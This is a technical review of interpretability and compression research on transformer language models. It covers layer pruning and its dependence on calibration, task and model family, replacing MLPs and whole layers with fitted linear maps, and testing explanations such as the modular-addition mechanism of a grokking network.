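Garcia also tracked the two distances through training. In Pythia-1.4B, the average difference between the two distances across pairs of neighbouring layers rose from 0.03 nats before training to 0.40 at the end. The median at the end was only 0.07, so a few pairs account for most of the average. This is evidence that training specialises some layers but leaves many neighbours nearly interchangeable. It is hard to reconcile with either the view that most layers are alike or the view that each has its own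 job.

### Dependence on the calibration

Choosing which layers to delete requires some text and a measure of damage. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of text and measure, which they call the calibration configuration, determines which layers look redundant. On what they call the structural view, redundancy is a property of the trained model, so every sensible configuration should identify roughly the same layers. On their functional view, redundancy depends on the purpose of the pruning.

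They deleted seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using two criteria to choose the layers. One was to keep perplexity low on web text, and the other was to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. They ran seven search methods under each criterion, from a simple ranking of single deletions to evolutionary search. Searches using perplexity mostly selected consecutive layers in the middle and later parts of the stack, while searches using the commonsense measure selected more scattered ones.

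Layers that looked redundant for answering commonsense questions were still needed for predicting text. When Kim and colleagues deleted seven layers from Qwen3-8B using the simplest search, average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 15.6 to 25.4 under the first configuration and to 7,165 under the second.

Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks gives the functional view less support. In the same comparison, accuracy averaged 58.9% for the model chosen by perplexity and 55.4% for the one chosen on commonsense questions, against 74.1% for the intact model. If the purpose determined which layers were redundant, pruning for commonsense questions should have helped on commonsense benchmarks. It didn't in this comparison, though it did in Llama 3.1 8B, by 3.2 points. Changing the configuration moved accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5.

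The search methods also produced different sets of deleted layers within the same configuration. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of layers in both divided by the number in either, so two sets of seven that share four layers have an overlap of 0.4. Under the perplexity configuration, the average overlap was 0.63 in the Llama models and 0.36 in Qwen3-8B. Many different sets may be about equally good. If so, there is no single list of redundant layers, even for one model and one purpose.

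Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the text and the measure of damage together, so their results don't show which of the two mattered. Garcia's results hint that the text may matter less than the measure. Ranking 24 pruned versions of Qwen3-8B by damage gave nearly the same order on film reviews as on Wikipedia, with a rank correlation of 0.985. But both collections are ordinary English prose, and a high correlation is easy to get when the versions range from nearly intact to ruined. Also, when Garcia switched from a mixture of code, dialogue and poetry to Wikipedia text in GPT-2 Medium, the most similar pair of neighbouring layers changed from the fifth and sixth to the second and third.

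These results count against a strong version of the idle-layer view. If a layer did almost nothing, it should look redundant under every configuration.

### Dependence on the task

The early pruning papers showed signs that some abilities suffer more than others. When Men and colleagues pruned Llama 2-7B, it kept its MMLU score, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning reduced Llama 2-70B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems and on a test of commonsense completions. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed flat for a while as layers were removed, even when it had to write out its reasoning first, so the length of the answer can't fully explain the difference.

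Average perplexity can also hide such differences. When Garcia deleted the layer of Qwen3-8B that interchange ranked first, perplexity rose by only 2.5%. But accuracy on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the exact last word of a passage, fell from 66.2% to 49.6%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of pronouns did not fall.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied what pruned models lose. They deleted about a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers that the intact ones had written. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks such as maths and programming. One pruned model set up a problem correctly but then calculated that 32 × 6 = 364.

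They tested arithmetic by itself by asking models for the first token of the answer to questions such as "(7 + 5) − 6". Average accuracy across three model families was 72.5% before pruning, 29% after pruning and 51.1% after fine-tuning. The models write out no intermediate steps in this test, so their errors can't come from losing track of a long solution.

The loss persisted even when Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the pruned models on solutions to the same kind of maths problem. Llama reached 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. They also tested a published model whose developers had removed half its layers and then trained it on another 94 billion tokens. It still did poorly on simple arithmetic, although its developers had also trained it differently in several other ways.

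If every layer improves the same estimate a little, as the similar-corrections view holds, deleting eight of them might leave enough precision to choose among four answers but too little to produce the right digit in arithmetic. The results of deleting single layers are harder to explain this way. In the same study, accuracy on maths and code dropped sharply when any of a few particular layers was deleted, while summaries stayed about as good except where a deletion damaged the model's writing in general. The layers responsible for the drops differed between models and between tasks. This favours the view that some layers do special jobs, or contain a few mechanisms on which those tasks depend.

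### Dependence on the model

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, argue that redundancy is arranged differently in different model families. They recorded the stream entering each layer and calculated $S_{ij}$, the average cosine similarity between the streams entering layers $i$ and $j$. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, high similarity was mostly confined to layers near each other. In Qwen models it extended across much of the stack. They summarise this with a locality score,

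$$\mathrm{RLS} = -\log_2 \bar S,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average over all pairs of different layers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.149 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.685, which correspond to average similarities of 0.45 and 0.62.

The score measures only the average similarity, so a few tight groups of layers can score the same as a weak resemblance among all layers. Yun and colleagues use it only to decide how many groups to form, then choose deletions from the full table of similarities. Spreading the deletions across groups helped a great deal. With seven layers removed from Qwen3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 to 22.2 with their method and to 231 with the ShortGPT method.

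Similar streams don't imply similar layers, as Yun and colleagues themselves point out. Two layers can receive much the same stream and still add unrelated things to it. Qwen3-8B has more similar streams than Llama-3.1-8B, but Garcia found its layers much harder to substitute. Its lowest replacement distance was 0.171 nats, compared with Llama's 0.005.

Similarity is also a weaker guide to pruning than measured damage. Deleting seven layers with Yun and colleagues' method raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.2 to 27.9. Kim and colleagues deleted seven layers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, and perplexity rose from the same starting value to 13.1. Similarity scores also don't measure how strongly later layers amplify the effect of a missing update, which error-propagation scores are meant to estimate.

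The difference between Llama and Qwen may come from their training data and procedure rather than their architecture. Garcia tested one suspected architectural cause, rotary position encoding, by training small models with and without it. In both cases, the gap between interchange and replacement varied with the distance between layers in a similar way. If training matters more than design, developers can change some of the redundancy, as proponents of the idle-layer view claim.

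### Layers that matter for mathematics

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) provides the best evidence that a layer's importance is more than an artefact of measurement, even if redundancy depends on the test, the task and the model. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues studied four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were the base model and three versions trained further on instructions, on the output of a stronger reasoning model, or through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They deleted one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero and tested the result on two sets of maths problems.

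The same layers mattered in all four versions. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, reduced maths accuracy by as much as 60–80%, and the pattern held from easy to hard problems. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the most damaging deletions reduced accuracy by only 10–30%. Except for the earliest layers, no layer stood out on any test as ruining the model's language when deleted. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently but got the maths wrong.

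This supports the view that layers do different jobs, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that neighbouring middle layers are interchangeable for every purpose. It also refines Gromov and colleagues' suggestion that deeper layers support reasoning, because the critical layers in Llama are near the middle of its 32 layers.

The finding is compatible with the functional view of Kim and colleagues, because a layer's importance can depend on the task and still be stable for a given task. The finding also does not show that these layers are specific to mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting layer 23 of Qwen also produced many more unmatched brackets in computer code, so the layer may contribute something that several tasks that require exactness need.

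All four versions of each model also started from the same pretrained weights. Their agreement shows that later training preserved an existing arrangement, but not that another training run would have produced the same one. Nepal and colleagues used only deletion, so mean ablation would be needed to check whether the damage comes from losing a constant that the layer adds.

### An experiment that could separate the views

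None of these studies varies the test, the task and the training run together. A better experiment would train several copies of one model from different random starting weights, some with the usual design and some with a change meant to make deep layers more useful. For every layer, researchers would compare the damage from deletion, replacement by a neighbour, interchange and a mean update. They would measure it separately on ordinary text, factual questions, one-token arithmetic and bracket matching. They would also choose layers to prune using every pairing of text type and damage measure, which Kim and colleagues did not do.

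| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Similar corrections | A neighbour can replace most middle layers on every task, and does better than deletion |
| Different jobs in a fixed order | Replacement fails for particular tasks at similar depths in every copy |
| Idle deep layers | Deleting deep layers costs little on any task in the usual design and much more in the changed one |
| Wrong unit | Damage appears at different layers in different copies, and restoring a few heads or neurons repairs most of it |

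Mixed results are likely, since the middle of a model could contain many similar layers and a few specialised ones. The tests take little compute. Garcia's comparison of all 276 pairs in GPT-2 Medium took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Training the copies would take far more, because they would have to be large enough to do arithmetic reliably before anyone deleted a layer.

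## How much of a layer one matrix can replace

A layer that a model relies on might still compute something simple. To test this, researchers replace the layer, or more often one of its sublayers, with a single matrix. A matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the directions of its input, but its output for two features together is always the sum of its outputs for each. If the model works as well with the matrix, it didn't rely on the nonlinear functions of the part that was replaced, at least on the test text.

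### Fitting the matrix

The researcher runs the intact model on ordinary text and records the component's input $x$ and output $y$ at every token. Least squares then gives the matrix $W$ and the constant vector $b$ for which $Wx + b$ comes closest to $y$ on average:

$$W = C_{yx}\,C_{xx}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[y] - W\,\mathbb{E}[x],$$

where $C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $C_{yx}$ is the covariance between outputs and inputs. The solution is exact and needs no training. Finally, the researcher puts the matrix in the component's place in the live model and measures how much the loss or perplexity rises.

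The quality of the fit has its own measure, which Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, calls linear recoverability:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{lin}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - Wx - b\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \mathbb{E}[y]\rVert^2},$$

computed on tokens that played no part in the fit. A score of 1 means that the matrix predicts the output perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than the average output.

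Recoverability depends on the inputs as well as the component. Suppose a neuron sets negative numbers to zero and receives −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line, $0.75 + 0.5x$, misses each output by 0.25, which gives a recoverability of 0.91. If the same neuron receives only positive numbers, its recoverability is 1.

### The MLPs of three small models

Whipp measured every MLP in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m (a small model with the Llama design) on text from Wikipedia. Each model has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and a stream of 768 numbers.

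| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Recoverability changes sharply between neighbouring layers and follows no pattern with depth that is shared across models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and the same nonlinear function, yet GPT-2's middle MLPs are far less linear. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines recoverability. The comparison shows that the nonlinear function alone doesn't determine it, but the two models also differ in how they encode positions and in whether the attention sublayer runs before the MLP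 or alongside it. Isolating the effect of training would require several separately trained copies of one architecture.

The overall pattern in each model stayed much the same when Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Individual figures are less reliable. GPT-2's layer 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 in a cross-validation test, which repeats the fit on different parts of the text.

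A matrix can also score high by predicting very little of the output. Suppose that one output coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and is perfectly predictable, while 100 others have a variance of 0.04 each and are unpredictable. The recoverability is $1000/1004 = 0.996$, although the matrix fails on 100 of the 101 coordinates. This happens in GPT-2's layer 2, where a matrix that writes in only one direction achieves at least 90% of the layer's score, and the median coordinate has a recoverability of 0.16. Pythia's layer 0 scores lower overall, at 0.92, but its median coordinate reaches 0.89 and the matrix needs 376 directions, so this MLP is close to linear across much more of its output.

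### Matrices that haven't finished training

One could also find the matrix by gradient descent, but stopping too early can make a nearly linear MLP look strongly nonlinear. For GPT-2's layer 1, Whipp found that a matrix trained this way had a recoverability of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution.

The cause is that the inputs vary about 30 million times more in one direction than in another. If the step size suits the direction with the largest variance, each step of plain gradient descent removes a fraction of the error in each direction equal to that direction's variance divided by the largest. After 3,000 steps, 95% of the error is gone in a direction with a thousandth of the largest variance, but only 0.3% in a direction with a millionth. Whipp's matrix needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

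### Adding products of features

If a matrix can't predict the rest of an MLP's output, products of features might. Whipp kept the best matrix fixed and trained an additional bilinear term,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16} (p_k\cdot x)(q_k\cdot x)\,r_k,$$

in which each of the 16 parts multiplies two readings of the input and adds the result along a direction $r_k$. For more than half of the 36 MLPs this raised the recoverability by less than 0.01, and the largest gain was 0.13. The gain had no relation to how much the matrix had left unexplained (a correlation of 0.004). In llama-160m, the term added 0.004 for layer 4 and 0.078 for layer 1, although the matrix had missed more of layer 4's output.

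Whipp takes this as a sign that the remainder involves more complicated or more widely distributed structure. But each of the 3,072 neurons in a llama-160m MLP multiplies two numbers, so 16 products could fail where thousands would succeed. Whipp acknowledges that a larger term might do better.

A quadratic function, which can use every product of two inputs, worked well in a simpler network. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) used one to approximate a small classifier of handwritten digits and explained over 95% of the variance in its output. The variance left unexplained by a linear function began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps, while the variance left unexplained by the quadratic stayed nearly constant. The classifier therefore seems to have learned linear features first and pairwise products later. Belrose and Rigg measured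 this on artificial inputs that imitate the digits, and language may not be as simple.

### Why a good fit can still be costly

Putting the matrices into the live models gave costs that recoverability didn't predict.

| Model and layer | Linear recoverability | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
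| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

A matrix that fits an MLP better does not always raise perplexity less when it replaces that MLP. At layer 10, Pythia's MLP had a recoverability of 0.86 and GPT-2's had 0.67, but replacing Pythia's raised perplexity by 12 points and replacing GPT-2's raised it by 5.5. Comparisons within one model are safer, because the intact models have different perplexities. In llama-160m, replacing the MLP of layer 0 raised perplexity almost nine times as much as replacing that of layer 10, even though the fit was far better at layer 0.

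Recoverability counts all errors of the same size equally, but later layers don't. For small errors, the cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon_i^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_i^2$ is the mean squared error in direction $i$ and $s_i$ is how strongly the rest of the model reacts to errors in that direction. An error of 4 costs 0.04 where $s_i$ is 0.01 and 4 where $s_i$ is 1. In layer 0 of llama-160m, Whipp's bilinear term improved the fit by only 0.002 but cut the cost from 76 points to 43, so a tiny part of the variance was responsible for much of the damage.

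*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) shows the same effect without fitting a matrix. In layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2, Salfati kept only the directions of the stream with the most variance. Keeping eight of the 768 directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145. Halfway up the stack in Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance had only 4% overlap with the 128 that best predicted the last layer's output, compared with about 3% expected for two random sets of that size.

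Within a model, though, larger errors tend to go with larger changes in the model's prediction. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted a separate map around each token, using the 64 tokens with the most similar streams. Each map acts on one position at a time, so it can't use information from elsewhere in the text. Yoo then replaced the layer's output with the map's output and measured the change in the model's prediction as a KL divergence. The rank correlation between the map's error and the divergence, averaged over layers, was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

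Yoo infers that the important computation is concentrated in the part of the update that the maps miss. The correlation is weak evidence, because a larger disturbance will usually change the output more, whatever it contains. The right comparison would be random errors of the same size, like the shuffled changes that Kousar and Zia used. The correlation also fell to 0.06 where the linear maps fitted worst, while small nonlinear networks still gave 0.53 there, so the missed part depends on the kind of map. Since 64 examples can't determine a full matrix of this size, the results concern many local approximations, not one matrix for the whole layer.

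### Replacement costs in six models

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) used the same method on larger models, replacing one MLP at a time with a matrix fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5, +0.4% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
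| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but this was not true of any layer tested in Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B. Some of the increase in the larger models may come from poorly estimated matrices, since 10,000 tokens is not many for estimating the 2,561 coefficients that each output coordinate has in Pythia-2.8B.

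If replacing an MLP with a matrix barely raises perplexity, the MLP may be close to linear, or the model may hardly need it. Suppose that replacing an MLP with its average output raises perplexity by 2.0% and replacing it with the best matrix raises it by 1.6%. The matrix has prevented only a fifth of the damage, so the small rise is weak evidence that the MLP is close to linear. Balogh concludes that most of what MLPs compute is close to linear but doesn't make this comparison, and Whipp's results suggest that it matters. In two MLPs of TinyLlama-1.1B, matrices explained only 4–7% of the variance, which makes them close to constants, yet they raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from 19.8.

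The nonlinear functions also have effects that the average loss may not capture. *NerVE* (2026) reports that they put variance back into directions that had been nearly inactive. This doesn't refute Balogh, since later layers may not use those directions.

### A gate that chooses between the matrix and the MLP

An MLP might behave like a matrix on most tokens and need its nonlinear functions on a few. To test this, Balogh measured how much the loss at each position rose when the matrix replaced the MLP, then trained a gate to predict which positions were safe. In its simplest form the gate is a logistic regression,

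$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + c)}},$$

and the model uses the matrix wherever $g(x)$ is above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium this adds 1,025 parameters per layer. Larger gates did no better overall.

In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25–56% of positions to the matrix, which raised perplexity by less than 1%. In 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity fell, by at most 0.10%. But the gates were poor at distinguishing positions labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. Given one of each, they ranked the pair correctly only 54–61% of the time.

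Balogh attributes this to how unevenly the rise in loss is spread across positions. In layer 12, the median rise was 0.003 nats, but one position in 20 had a rise of at least 0.45. The gate's choice therefore makes little difference at most positions, and a gate needs little skill to score well. At layer 8, sending a random 40% of positions to the matrix should produce about 40% of the 1.6% increase from sending all of them, or 0.6%. The small improvements are doubtful too, because Balogh picked the best of four gates for each layer.

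In Balogh's tests, a token's identity was a poor predictor of how much worse the matrix did than the MLP. Balogh ran these tests because the gates at first seemed to separate grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Thirteen properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the difference between the matrix and the MLP. For layer 12, Balogh also listed 221 tokens for which the matrix did badly on average. Of these, 149 appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to test. The matrix still did badly on only 47 of them, and it did better than the MLP on 40. A token's difference in the first set of articles had a correlation of 0.04 with its difference in the second set, and −0.06 with its difference in passages of fiction.

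A lookup table of difficult tokens would clearly work badly, but a token's identity may still play a part. The list required only ten occurrences of each token, which gives a noisy average when a few positions have very large values, and selecting only the highest averages tends to shrink correlations. A separate comparison was also inconclusive. In layer 23, gates scored 0.605 from context alone and 0.567 from the token's vector alone (0.5 is guessing), but a gate that used only the token's type scored 0.607.

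### Whether the nonlinearity did harm

Balogh next permanently replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium and fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity first rose from 22.98 to 27.09, then fell to 20.64 over 2,000 training steps. The final perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original model's, and Balogh concludes that the four MLPs were "actively harmful".

The control experiment weakens this claim. Ordinary fine-tuning, with all the MLPs in place, improved perplexity by 14.8%. With more training, the model with four matrices reached a 13.5% improvement. The improvement therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning, and the matrices seem to have made it slightly smaller. Whipp ran a similar control on one MLP in GPT-2. After the same fine-tuning, perplexity was 6.9 points below the original model's with the matrix and 20.7 points below it with the MLP.

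One version of Balogh's model did beat ordinary fine-tuning, with an improvement of 17.3%. It kept the four MLPs and used trained gates to mix their outputs with those of the matrices. This shows that the mixture helped, but it is poor evidence that the MLPs were harmful, because they still supplied about a third of the mixture.

The four matrices also did badly on other text. After fine-tuning, perplexity on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels, was 38.6% above the original model's. Balogh attributes this to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but inserting the matrices had already raised perplexity by 36.7% before any fine-tuning. Matrices fitted to Wikipedia text were evidently worse substitutes on fiction.

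### Replacing whole layers

A matrix can also stand in for a whole layer, but then the fit needs more care because the layer's output contains its input. Suppose that the input has a variance of 100 and the layer adds an update with a variance of 4 that is unrelated to the input. The output has a variance of 104. Copying the input leaves an error of 4, so the score is

$$1 - \frac{4}{104} \approx 0.96,$$

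even though the copy predicts nothing about the update.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported linearity scores close to 0.99 for whole layers in several model families. The scores fell markedly when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input and scored only the update. They attribute the high scores partly to the small size of the updates. They also found that a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest in some layers of OPT-1.3B, similar to the skew Balogh found.

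Salfati scored the update alone. In Mistral 7B, the score rose with depth, from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in layer 15, 0.64 in layer 25 and 0.93 in layer 31, the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 in every layer, which seems to conflict with Whipp's MLP scores, which were as low as 0.22. One possible reason is that Salfati didn't subtract the average update. If every update is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and a varying part with a variance of 1, predicting only that vector scores $9/10$.

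Replacing Mistral's last layer, which has 218 million parameters, with a single matrix of 6.3 million raised perplexity by 1.71, about 15% of the intact model's 11.3. Skipping just that layer's MLP raised it by 3.05, so the matrix preserved something useful. But when Salfati replaced five layers one after another, the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151.

Salfati gives two reasons. Each matrix adds an error that stays in the stream, and the altered stream differs from the one the next matrix was fitted to. The second effect is hard to separate from the ordinary differences between layers. Layer 25 scores only 0.64 in the intact model, so one would expect the fit to fall if the replacements moved down from the top of the stack. The perplexities also come from only 16 text samples.

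Replacing several layers worked better in other experiments. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, compared replacing parts of a model with matrices to deleting those parts. The figures are average accuracies on eight benchmarks, on which both intact models score 70.2%.

| Layers affected | Mistral-7B, deleted | Mistral-7B, matrices | Llama-3.1-8B, deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, matrices |
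|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 59.4% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 37.3% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 50.4% |

Replacing four layers of Mistral with matrices was barely better than deleting four layers. The matrices helped much more when deletion seriously damaged the model. The two methods chose their layers differently, so the matrices may not account for all of the improvement.

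Attention sublayers were easier to replace. Mistral scored 70.0% with eight of them replaced by matrices and 69.4% with eight deleted. The matrices act on each position separately, so they can't bring in information from other tokens. The eight sublayers they replaced therefore moved little information that the benchmarks required.

Erdogan and colleagues chose the sublayers with a mathematical bound on the error of the fit. If $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations, which measure how well each direction of the output matches some direction of the input, the unexplained share of the variance is at most

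$$\sum_i (1 - \rho_i^2).$$

The bound can help rank sublayers but is little use for estimating the size of the error. With 4,096 correlations of 0.99, the bound is about 82, while the unexplained share would be 0.02 and can't exceed 1.

A third approach fits one matrix to a whole run of layers. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and multiplied the output of the last MLP before the gap by a matrix $T$, chosen so that

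$$\hat h + m\,T \approx h_{\text{after}},$$

where $m$ is that MLP's output, $\hat h$ is the stream just before the MLP adds it and $h_{\text{after}}$ is the stream after the removed layers in the intact model. Perplexity on LAMBADA was 3.1 originally, 2,217 with plain deletion and 20 with the matrix. Benchmark accuracy was 90% of the original, compared with 82% after plain deletion.

Fitting one matrix to the whole run of layers avoids one of Salfati's problems, since no matrix receives a stream that another has already distorted. A failure with five separate matrices therefore doesn't show that one matrix can't replace all five layers together. But a perplexity more than six times the original is still a large loss. The choice of text matters here too, since accuracy fell to 80% of the original when Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted the matrix to ordinary web text instead of instructions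 and answers.

### What a linear fit says about a layer's role

To interpret a cheap replacement, one also needs the cost of replacing the component with its average output.

| Cost of the average | Cost of the matrix | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model hardly needs the varying part of the output on this text |
| High | Low | The model needs the varying part, and a linear version is enough |
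| High | High | The matrix misses something the model needs, however good the fit |

Only the middle row is evidence that the component performs a linear operation that matters. Even then, the matrix alone doesn't show what the operation does. It might move a feature into a direction that later layers can use, strengthen a feature that is already there, or cancel part of an earlier update. A matrix for GPT-2 contains about 590,000 numbers, and finding out what they do requires the same patching experiments as before.

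A successful replacement can still rule out some roles, such as detecting that two features occur together, which a matrix can't do. Suppose an MLP should write 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, the best linear fit gives −0.25 when neither is present, 0.25 when one is and 0.75 when both are. Its recoverability is 0.67, although it gets no case exactly right. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, the recoverability falls to 0.18.

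The text has to contain the cases that matter. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

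The useful test for the hypothetical layer that joins "thim" and "ble" is to replace its MLP with a matrix and measure the model's predictions after split words. A matrix adds one vector for "thim" and another for "ble", regardless of which pieces they appear with. If the model still correctly predicts what follows "thimble" and "humble", it doesn't need this MLP to detect the combination. A recoverability of 0.96 on ordinary text wouldn't show that the matrix is enough for split words, because they could account for most of the missing 4%.

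## Whether a written explanation can take a component's place

Even if a matrix can replace an MLP, the MLP's purpose may remain unknown. A stricter test of a component's proposed role is to write the explanation as a formula or program that produces the component's output, install it in the component's place and check whether the model still works. A vague explanation can't pass, because the program has to give a definite output on every input. The program also has to do better than deleting the component, because if the model doesn't need the component, a program can pass without explaining anything.

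### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success comes from a small transformer that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The model has four attention heads, 512 neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it at first only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

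The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score

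$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. At the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a turn. Leaving out whole turns, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 50 at 22/113. Together they make 66/113, which is where 37 lies. One frequency isn't enough, because eight units at this frequency make 112/113 of a turn, so 45 lies almost on top of 37. The network used five frequencies, and the others rule 45 out. With equal weights, the scores are:

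| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation inside the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When they replaced all 433 activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3%, from $2.41\times10^{-7}$ to $2.48\times10^{-7}$, and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the terms in each formula that depend on $a+b$, the loss fell by 77%.

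The ablations supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. If the explanation is right, the output should also depend on just ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

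This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the explanation correctly predicted what the network could and couldn't do without. The rewrite isn't quite complete, since the formulas contain coefficients fitted to each neuron and 79 neurons kept their original activations. The network also performs only one task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

The explanation is specific to this trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings had produced different mechanisms for the same task. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here.

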